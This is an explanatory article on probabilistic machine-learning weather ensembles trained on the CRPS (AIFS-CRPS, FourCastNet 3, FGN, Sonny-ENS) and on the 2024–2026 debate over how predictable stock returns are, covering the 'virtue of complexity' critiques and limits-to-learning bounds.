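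A perfect ensemble member is a random draw from the conditional distribution of Y given X, like the outcome of a past case with exactly the same X, so Cover's formula for nearest neighbours applies to ensemble members too. One perfect member has an expected squared error of twice the MMSE, and the average of M perfect members has an expected squared error of (1 + 1/M) × MMSE.

The table applies this to an outcome with variance 1 and a ceiling R² of 0.25.

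| Forecast | Standard deviation | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional mean | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Average of 50 perfect members | 0.51 | 0.765 |
| Average of 10 perfect members | 0.57 | 0.825 |
| Overall mean | 0 | 1.00 |
| Conditional mean, stretched to full amplitude | 1 | 1.00 |
| One perfect member | 1 | 1.50 |

A perfect ensemble member can have twice the squared error of a smooth map and still be exactly what an ensemble user needs. Stretching the conditional mean, which is roughly what the modified loss does at each wavelength, gives a realistic amplitude with less squared error than a perfect member, but provides only one scenario.

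In a perfect ensemble, the average variance among members equals the minimum mean squared error (MMSE), so forecasters compare the spread with the error of the ensemble mean. The ratio of the two, corrected for the number of members, should be 1. But a ratio near 1 does not show that the forecast's error is near the MMSE, because drawing members at random from past weather on the same calendar date also gives a ratio close to 1, without using any information about the current state of the atmosphere.

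Networks trained on squared error make poor ensemble members because each forecast already averages over possible storms. Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that this smoothing reduces the differences between members, so the ensemble is too confident.

### Training on the ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, grades a forecast distribution against a single outcome. If F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, then

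CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz,

where 1[y ≤ z] is 1 if the outcome y is at most z and 0 otherwise. For each z this is a Brier score, so the earlier decomposition applies at every threshold. The expected CRPS is a floor set by the conditional distribution plus the squared distance between F and that distribution, added up over all thresholds. The best forecast is therefore the whole conditional distribution.

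A network can estimate the CRPS from as few as two members, x₁ and x₂:

½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|.

The last term lowers the score, and so improves it, when the members differ. Suppose the outcome is −1 or +1 with equal probability. If both members are 0, which is the smooth forecast, the score is always 1. If each member is an independent draw of −1 or +1, the average score is 0.5. Squared error ranks these forecasts the other way, averaging 1 for the smooth forecast and 2 for a random draw.

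In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) trained an ECMWF network in this way. They fed it fresh random noise for each member at every six-hour step, and it learned to turn the noise into plausible differences in the weather between members. They had to adjust the score slightly, because the two-member formula gives zero whenever x₁ equals the outcome, however absurd x₂ is. Mixing in 5% of the ordinary CRPS fixes this, because the ordinary CRPS counts each member's zero distance from itself and so gives less credit for spread.

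In tests from February to September 2024, the network's scores were 5–20% better than those of the physics-based ensemble for most variables above the surface, but could be worse at the highest levels. Its ensemble members still had realistic detail after ten days, while ECMWF's network trained on squared error had lost much of it. Outside the tropics, the spread among members was too large for several variables. Lang and colleagues think this is because the network started from disturbances designed for the physics-based ensemble, which has larger errors. ECMWF put the system into daily use on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025).

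### Good scores at every place are not enough

The CRPS applies to one number at a time, so developers average it over all places and variables. Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) point out in *FourCastNet 3* that this average doesn't measure whether the values at different places are consistent with each other. If the members of a perfect ensemble are shuffled separately at each place, a map may combine one member's weather in Paris with another's in Versailles. The resulting maps are physically impossible, but the average CRPS is unchanged because each place still has the same set of values.

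The damage appears in any quantity that combines values from different places. Suppose rainfall at 100 points in a river basin varies together, with a standard deviation of 1 at each point. The basin average then also has a standard deviation of 1. Shuffling a large ensemble separately at each point reduces that to 0.1, and the forecaster would badly underestimate the risk of a flood.

Bonev and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss, which applies the CRPS to the waves that make up the map. In tests on weather from 2020, FourCastNet 3 beat the physics-based ensemble and almost matched GenCast, a Google DeepMind model that learns the joint distribution of the whole map. GenCast produces each map by refining noise in many steps, so a 15-day forecast takes eight minutes. FourCastNet 3 takes one minute, though on different hardware. After 15 days, the energy in a FourCastNet 3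 ensemble member stayed within about 20% of the true value at every wavelength. Bonev and colleagues credit both the loss and the design of the network, so the result does not isolate the effect of the extra term.

ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2* (2026), in daily use since 12 May 2026, takes a related approach by training on a multi-scale loss. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) describes the calculation, which smooths each map by different amounts, takes differences to separate large patterns from small ones, and applies the score to each set of patterns. A shuffled ensemble would score badly because its smoothed values, each an average over many places, would have far too little spread. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025) introduced the loss and states that it can reduce spurious variability at chosen scales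 with little extra computation.

### Joint forecasts learned from marginals

Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, found that a suitable network can produce realistic maps without any such extra term. Their model, FGN (functional generative network), predicts six variables at 13 levels of the atmosphere and six at the surface on a quarter-degree grid, or about 87 million numbers for every six-hour step. The loss is the two-member CRPS, averaged over these numbers with fixed weights. No term compares two places or two variables, so the training uses even less information about dependence than the pairwise methods described earlier.

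Such a loss can't guarantee a good joint forecast. A separate model for each place, with its own random noise, could minimise it perfectly and still give independent weather in neighbouring towns. FGN prevents this by limiting the source of randomness:

1. For each member and each step, the program draws 32 random numbers.
2. It multiplies them by a matrix and passes the results to normalisation layers throughout the network, which rescale and shift the internal signals.
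3. The same adjustment applies at every point on the globe, so each draw in effect gives a slightly different network, which then computes the entire map.

For a given starting state, the possible maps therefore depend on only 32 random numbers, although each map contains 87 million values. The network has to produce the right spread everywhere from those 32 numbers, and cannot add independent noise at each place.

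A small example suggests why this favours realistic maps. Suppose two neighbouring towns have equally uncertain temperatures and the network has one random number, z. It could add z to both temperatures, or add z to one and subtract it from the other, and the loss would be the same. But the towns have similar inputs and the network uses the same weights for both, so adding z to both is much easier. Alet and colleagues similarly speculate that, under these constraints, the easiest way to get all the separate distributions right may be to learn how they depend on one another. AIFS-CRPS instead uses separate noise at each point of its internal grid.

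The final system combines four separately trained networks to account for uncertainty about the weights. Alet and colleagues compared it with GenCast on data from 2023, using 56 ensemble members for each.

| What they measured | FGN's average improvement over GenCast |
|---|---|
| CRPS at single places | 6.5% |
| Root mean squared error of the ensemble mean | 5.8% |
| CRPS of averages over areas 120 to 3,828 km wide | 8.7% |
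| CRPS of the highest value in such areas | 7.5% |
| CRPS of wind speed, calculated from its two components | 4.8% |
| CRPS of the difference in geopotential between the 300 and 500 hPa levels | 7.8% |

The results in the last four rows depend on how places or variables vary together. Better forecasts at single places would also improve these results somewhat, so the gains do not measure dependence alone. However, an ensemble with independent noise at each place would do very badly on area averages. FGN also predicted tropical cyclone tracks three days ahead about as accurately as GenCast did two days ahead. Part of this gain came from FGN's shorter time steps, which make storms easier to track.

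The final stage of training used forecasts of up to eight steps. This could teach the model dependence between places indirectly, because an unrealistic map leads to a poor forecast at the next step. The researchers therefore also trained a single network of GenCast's size on one step at a time. It still beat GenCast on more than 90% of single-place targets, by 2.7% on average, and generally did better on the joint measures too. This is the best evidence that the architecture, rather than the multi-step training, produces the realistic maps.

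Some of the humidity maps contain faint honeycomb patterns that follow the network's internal mesh, perhaps because 32 random numbers make values at nearby places too strongly correlated. The one-step version occasionally produced wildly unphysical weather late in a forecast, and one of the larger networks was so unstable that the researchers replaced it. They tested only certain features of the joint distribution, so errors in other combinations of variables could remain.

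### Cheaper ensembles in 2026

Training on the CRPS no longer requires a specialised network or a lot of computation. In *U-Cast*, Rühling Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu (2026) trained a standard image-processing network first on absolute error and then briefly on the CRPS. They created randomness with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. On a coarser 1.5-degree grid, the model matched or beat GenCast and the physics-based ensemble after less than 12 GPU-days of training.

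*Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) reduced this to 2.7 days on an older type of GPU. For 2022, its ensemble had a lower CRPS than the physics-based ensemble on 96% of 570 combinations of variable and lead time, and its ratio of spread to error averaged 0.99. FGN's CRPS was 6.3% lower than that of Sonny-ENS on the main variables, but FGN used more than 100 times the training compute.

Cheon also found that dropout creates most of the initial differences between members in the tropics. Over the next three days, the spread grows by a factor of 4.2 near 50° north but only 1.5 at the equator. The pattern of growth has a correlation of 0.91 with a standard measure of how quickly small disturbances grow in the atmosphere. The network learned where the weather is hard to predict, although its training did not specify this pattern.

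Sonny-ENS had more information than the physics-based ensemble in this comparison. It starts from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. For a forecast starting at midnight, ERA5 uses observations up to nine hours later, according to Alet and colleagues, while the operational starting state uses them up to three hours later. Starting Sonny-ENS from the operational state raised its CRPS by 9–14% one day ahead, but by less than 1.5% after ten days. Some of this rise may be because Cheon trained and tested the network on ERA5, but the later observations also provide information that lowers the minimum achievable error at short lead times.

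### Is the conditional mean what users need?

Bonev and colleagues write that blurring forecasts can easily improve their squared error while rendering them "useless for all practical purposes". Lang and colleagues are less critical, citing evaluations in which models trained on squared error produced useful forecasts, including forecasts of many extreme events. The large-scale winds that steer a cyclone remain predictable for days, so a smooth forecast can show where the storm will go even if it understates the storm's strength.

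A forecast can also become more realistic without becoming more accurate. In *Implementation of AIFS v2*, Clare, Hahner and colleagues report that ECMWF's updated single-forecast model produces less smooth maps and more realistic vertical air movements, but that these improvements did not lead directly to better scores. A smoother map may be better for a user whose losses grow with the square of the temperature error.

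Even this user needs more than the mean map to forecast a nonlinear function of the weather. Wind power, for example, is proportional to the cube of wind speed over much of a turbine's range. If the speed is equally likely to be 5 or 15 metres per second, the mean is 10, and its cube is 1,000. The average of the two cubes is 1,750, so a power forecast calculated from the mean wind is 43% too low. The power forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the conditional mean of power, which the forecaster can estimate by calculating the power for each ensemble member and averaging the results.

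Averaging an ensemble's members also gives the mean map, but the range of possible storms can't be recovered from the mean map alone. With 50 perfect members, the average has a mean squared error only 2% above the MMSE. Real ensembles are not perfect, and ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, a guide for forecasters, warns that some windstorms appear weaker in its AI ensemble than in the physics-based one. But it also says that the AI ensemble identifies extremes better than the single forecast trained on squared error.

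## Stock returns, 2024 to 2026: too little signal or too little data?

The best forecasts of next month's US stock market return explain about 1–2% of its variance on new data, according to Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*. Many forecasts do worse than a constant, so their R² is negative. For return prediction in general, R² rarely exceeds 5%, as Laguerre (2026) notes in *Is sophistication a panacea?*

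These results have two possible explanations. The ceiling R² may be low because the inputs contain little information about future returns. Or it may be much higher, but forecasters cannot learn the conditional mean from the roughly 1,100 months of data since the late 1920s. Chen and colleagues argue for the second explanation and estimate that market returns are at least 20% predictable.

### What a small R² is worth

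Investors judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above the safe interest rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. Chen and colleagues show that for an investor who knows the conditional mean and invests in proportion to it, the average squared monthly Sharpe ratio is

ceiling R² / (1 − ceiling R²),

where R² measures the improvement over a forecast of zero. Even an R² of 1% is therefore valuable.

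Zhang (2026), in *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R2 and Directional Accuracy*, relates R² to how often a forecast gets the direction right. Suppose the forecast is right with probability p in every period, and whether it is right does not depend on the size of the move. The best forecast is then the predicted sign times (2p − 1) times the expected size of the move, and its R² is

κ(2p − 1)².

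The constant κ depends on the shape of the return distribution. It is 0.64 for a Gaussian, and Zhang estimates 0.55 for the S&P 500 and 0.48 for the Dow Jones. Published forecasts typically get the direction right 55–60% of the time, which for the S&P 500 implies an R² of only 0.6–2.2%. A forecast that gets the signs right but scales the sizes badly can easily have a negative R².

The formula assumes that the forecaster is equally confident about the direction every time. If forecasts and returns are jointly Gaussian instead, larger forecasts have the correct sign more often and tend to precede larger moves, so the same R² requires fewer correct signs.

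| Ceiling R² | Typical Sharpe ratio, monthly | Same, annualised | Correct directions, equal confidence | Correct directions, jointly Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 56% | 53% |
| 2% | 0.14 | 0.49 | 59% | 55% |
| 20% | 0.50 | 1.73 | 78% | 65% |

### Twelve thousand features from twelve months

The current dispute began with *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* by Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), which the Journal of Finance published in 2024. They start with 15 standard inputs, such as valuation ratios, interest rates, inflation and the previous month's return. They then form thousands of random weighted sums of these inputs and take the sine and cosine of each. The forecast is a weighted sum of these sines and cosines. In the most extreme case, they fit about 12,000 weights to 12 months of returns.

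With so many weights, infinitely many combinations of them fit the 12 returns exactly. Ridgeless regression uses the combination with the smallest sum of squared weights. Ridge regression minimizes the squared error plus a penalty, z times the sum of squared weights. The penalty shrinks the forecast, and the fit is no longer exact.

Kelly and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, once a model has more features than cases, adding features improves both expected accuracy and portfolio performance. A richer model can approximate the unknown conditional mean more closely, and in their analysis this gain outweighs the extra estimation error. On US data from 1926 to 2020, a strategy based on the forecasts had an annual Sharpe ratio up to about 0.47 higher than that of holding the market. The strategy also reduced its investment before 14 of 15 recessions.

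Most of these models had a clearly negative R². This is consistent with the profits, because forecasts that are too large lower R² but not the Sharpe ratio. If the ceiling R² is 2% and a forecast is always three times the conditional mean, its R² is 2% × (2 × 3 − 3²) = −6%. Tripling every position leaves an investor's Sharpe ratio unchanged.

Kelly works for AQR Capital Management, an investment firm, and Malamud is a consultant to it, as Chen and colleagues disclose.

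### What the large models had learned

In *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, a paper for a 2025 National Bureau of Economic Research conference, Stefan Nagel shows that the version with 12 months of data forecasts a weighted sum of the last 12 returns, with weights that depend on how closely each month's inputs resemble the current ones. With decades of data, such a method could find earlier periods with similar conditions, but most inputs change slowly within a year, so the most similar months are usually the most recent. The forecast therefore follows recent returns, a strategy known as momentum. It also becomes smaller when the inputs are volatile, because past months then resemble the current one less.

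Nagel imitated this with a simple rule that gives the last 12 returns weights proportional to 12, 11 and so on down to 1, and divides the total by the average variance of the inputs. The simple rule earned more for its risk than the large model did. After Nagel controlled for the rule's returns, the large model's abnormal return fell by about two-thirds and was no longer statistically significant. Both strategies made nearly all their gains before the end of the 1970s.

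A second test shows more directly that the model had not learned from the data to use momentum. Nagel added simulated noise to the returns so that losses tended to follow gains. A method that learns from its data should have put negative weights on recent returns, but the large model still put positive weights on them and lost money.

*High-Dimensional Learning in Finance* (Fallahgoul, 2025) derived bounds on the sample size that such models need. According to Nagel, these bounds imply that a model cannot learn complex relationships from samples as small as those Kelly and colleagues used. Fallahgoul also proved that rescaling the features within each training window changes the measure of similarity between months. Nagel found that this made little practical difference, since a simple multiple of the unscaled forecast had a correlation of 0.93 with the model's actual forecast.

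Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, explain why adding features can reduce the error even when there is nothing to learn. If the features are uncorrelated and useless, and there are γ times as many features as cases, the excess error of ridgeless regression is approximately

noise variance / (γ − 1), for γ above 1.

The error is ten times the noise variance at γ = 1.1, equal to it at γ = 2, and a thousandth of it at γ = 1,000. It falls because the fitted forecast shrinks towards a constant. An analyst who sees only the falling error might conclude that the larger model has found a signal.

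In their tests, forecasts that include a constant term performed no better than the average of the last 12 returns. R² relative to that average was between −0.02 and 0.00, and cross-validation chose the largest available penalty in 48% of months. The average is a weak benchmark because it is itself noisy. If returns were independent, its squared error would be about 8% above the minimum.

Kelly and colleagues had left out the constant term. Guo and colleagues found that the features acted as a constant instead, because they barely change within a year. When Guo and colleagues subtracted each feature's average over the training window, the annual Sharpe ratio in one of the main settings fell from 0.46 to 0.12. In another test, they replaced each window of features with one from a randomly chosen period. The average Sharpe ratio was 0.43 with both the real and the substituted features, compared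 with 0.51 for holding the market.

Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the challenges to their work have "little bearing" on its theory or findings. According to Guo and colleagues, Kelly and Malamud consider the momentum rule an unfair benchmark because Nagel derived it from the model's behaviour after the fact. That objection does not apply to the artificial reversals or to the historical average, which is a standard benchmark.

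The criticism is convincing for 12-month windows, but it does not show that the ceiling R² is low. Nobody could learn a complicated conditional mean from 12 returns, even if it explained half the variance. Guo and colleagues also tried longer windows and found no reliable gain. They take this as evidence that the standard inputs have no predictive power, but add that their results do not show that expected returns are constant. A lack of data could also explain why longer windows brought no reliable gain.

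### How the limits-to-learning gap works

Chen and colleagues try to separate the two explanations by calculating how badly a forecast should perform if there were nothing to predict. Their forecasts, like local averages, are weighted sums of the T past outcomes, with weights K₁ to K_T. The weights may depend in any way on the past and current inputs, but not on the outcomes. Ridge regression with a fixed penalty also has this form.

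Each past outcome is its conditional mean plus noise. If the noise terms are independent of one another and of the inputs, and all have variance σ², their contribution to the forecast has variance

σ²(K₁² + … + K_T²).

The limits-to-learning gap, L, is the average of the sum in brackets over the test cases. We can calculate it without using any outcomes. L is 1/k for an average of k neighbours and roughly d/T for least squares with d weights, which matches the earlier results.

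Since the noise variance is constant, the MMSE is σ². The forecast's mean squared error is at least (1 + L)σ², because any bias in the forecast can only increase it. Dividing by the variance of the outcome gives 1 − R² ≥ (1 + L)(1 − ceiling R²), and therefore

ceiling R² ≥ (R² + L) / (1 + L),

where R² is the forecast's result on new data.

Suppose R² = −0.5 and L = 1. The bound is (−0.5 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.25, so at least a quarter of the variance must be predictable. If the outcome were pure noise, fitting that noise would double the error and give an R² of −1. The forecast's R² is higher than that because part of the outcome is predictable.

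The bound is informative only if L is large. In a conference discussion of *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, Bryzgalova (2026) calculates that for a regression with two weights and 720 months, L is about 0.003, so small that it barely changes the measured R². Chen and colleagues therefore use up to 20,000 random features and a small penalty. The resulting forecast is too noisy to be useful, but its error is informative about the ceiling.

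### Simulations and the 20% estimate

To test the bound, Chen and colleagues took 14 real financial series as inputs and simulated outcomes with a known ceiling R² of 0, 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. The conditional mean was a curve applied to one random weighted sum of the inputs. As they added features, the forecast's R² fell quickly, while in most cases the bound rose towards the ceiling or stayed level. The bound sometimes exceeded the ceiling, especially when the ceiling was zero. After they subtracted a margin for sampling error, meant to give 95% confidence, the bound was always below the ceiling.

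They then trained on real data from 1933 to 1989 and tested on data from 1990 to 2024. They made one set of features with tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, and another with ReLU. The table shows some of the bounds after subtracting the margin, and the best R² any of their models achieved in the test period.

| Outcome | Bound on ceiling R², tanh | Bound on ceiling R², ReLU | Best R² achieved |
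|---|---|---|---|
| Market return | 9% | 19% | 2% |
| Dividend–price ratio | 24% | 33% | 2% |
| Dividend–earnings ratio | 67% | 41% | 42% |
| Treasury bill rate | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Term spread | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Inflation | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all 14 outcomes, the tanh bound correlated with the best R² at 0.80, which suggests the method detects real structure in some series. But for market returns, no model came close to either bound.

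### Is 20% credible?

Bryzgalova calls the idea elegant but warns that the numerator, R² + L, is a small difference between two large numbers. If L is 2.0, the bound is 10% when R² is −1.70 but 6.7% when R² is −1.80. Small choices in preparing the data, or a different draw of random features, could change the result considerably. With L = 2 and 420 test months, chance correlations between the new noise and the fitted noise are enough to give the bound a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

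The margin for sampling error is meant to allow for this, but its theory applies as the numbers of training and test months grow without limit. The theory also assumes the noise has no skew and the same fourth moment as a Gaussian. The table reports the highest bound across all the feature counts tried, which weakens the 95% guarantee.

The assumption of constant variance matters even more. Suppose returns are pure noise, L is 2, and the noise variance is 28% lower in the training months than in the test months. The forecast then contains less fitted noise than it would if the variance were constant. Its R² is −1.44 instead of −2, and the formula wrongly implies that at least 19% of the variance is predictable. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by dividing returns by their volatility over the previous 36 months. Their simulations with changing volatility also gave sound bounds, but moderate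 differences in variance could remain after the adjustment.

The noise must also be independent of all the inputs, including later ones, and financial data violate this condition. If share prices fall unexpectedly in March, the dividend–price ratio rises, and both that ratio and the March return are inputs to the forecast for April. The simulations do not test the effect of this dependence, because the simulated noise had no influence on the inputs.

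The two kinds of features also give very different lower bounds. These are 9% and 19% for market returns, and 17% and 0% for the variance of stock returns. Both bounds in each pair can be valid, since a lower bound may be far below the ceiling, but the difference shows how much the estimate depends on the analyst's choices.

Bryzgalova also notes that the bounds apply to transformed series. Chen and colleagues standardise each series, cap values more than three standard deviations from the mean, and remove the part that the previous month's value predicts. For the dividend–price ratio, the last step removes about 96% of the variance, so predicting 33% of the rest explains only about 1% of the original variance. Market returns lose almost nothing in this step because they have little persistence. But the cap affects 25 months, including October 1987 and October 2008. Earlier research found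 returns more predictable in recessions, so the cap may make the bound too low.

L cannot be calculated this way for boosted trees, random forests or neural networks that learn their own features, because the weights these models place on past outcomes depend on those outcomes themselves. Bryzgalova notes that these methods often give the best return forecasts. However, a valid bound on the ceiling would still apply to them.

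If the 20% estimate is right, an investor who knew the conditional mean would have a typical annual Sharpe ratio of 1.73, more than three times the market's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such a high ratio would be hard to explain with standard economic models, but respond that investors don't know the conditional mean either and face the same shortage of data as researchers. This would explain why the opportunity persists, but it also makes the claim hard to check, since nobody has produced a forecast with an R² near the bound. The 20% figure is therefore weak evidence of high predictability, although the argument does show that a negative R² is compatible with a substantial bound.

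### When the relationship itself changes

More data may not solve the problem if the relationship between inputs and returns changes, because older months then reflect a relationship that no longer holds. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the excess error by three terms. The first two are approximation error and estimation error, as for neural networks, and the third is the largest difference between the distribution in any training month and the current distribution. A longer training window reduces the estimation error but increases the third term.

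In their example, the conditional mean is a straight line plus a small wave of amplitude a, and the slope of the line changes by η each month. If all constants are one, a linear model fitted to k months has an error of

a² + 1/k + kη,

because it cannot represent the wave. A kernel model can represent it but learns more slowly, with an error of

k^(−2/3) + kη.

When a is 0.2 and η is 0.0001, the linear model has its lowest error, 0.060, with a 100-month window, and the kernel model has its lowest, 0.049, with a window of about 200 months. If the slope changes ten times as fast, the best windows shrink to about 32 and 50 months, and the errors rise to 0.103 and 0.124. The linear model is now more accurate, although its form is wrong. Capponi and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method can avoid some added error of this kind when conditions change.

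They also developed a procedure that chooses the model and the window together, based on recent performance. For 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016, its R² was 0.049, 14% higher than that of the best fixed window. This R² is measured against a forecast of zero, so a constant positive forecast could account for part of it. The procedure's advantage was clear in the 1990 recession, when its R² was 0.027 and those of the medium and long windows were negative. In the 2008 crisis, the advantage was very small (0.041 compared with 0.039). Grants from the Global Risk Institute and Fi-Tek, a financial software company, partly funded Capponi's research.

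Laguerre studied the same problem for ridge regression on random features. Below a certain penalty, the method cannot beat a forecast of zero, however strong the signal is. If the relationship changes between training and use, the method needs a stronger signal to beat that forecast at any given penalty. If the signal weakens after training, the change distorts the error more when the method uses more features.

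Changing relationships also affect what the 20% estimate means. Chen and colleagues define the ceiling as the R² of someone who knows the true conditional mean in every month. If the relationship changes in ways that can't be detected from the inputs or past returns, the ceiling can be lower for any forecaster who has only those data.
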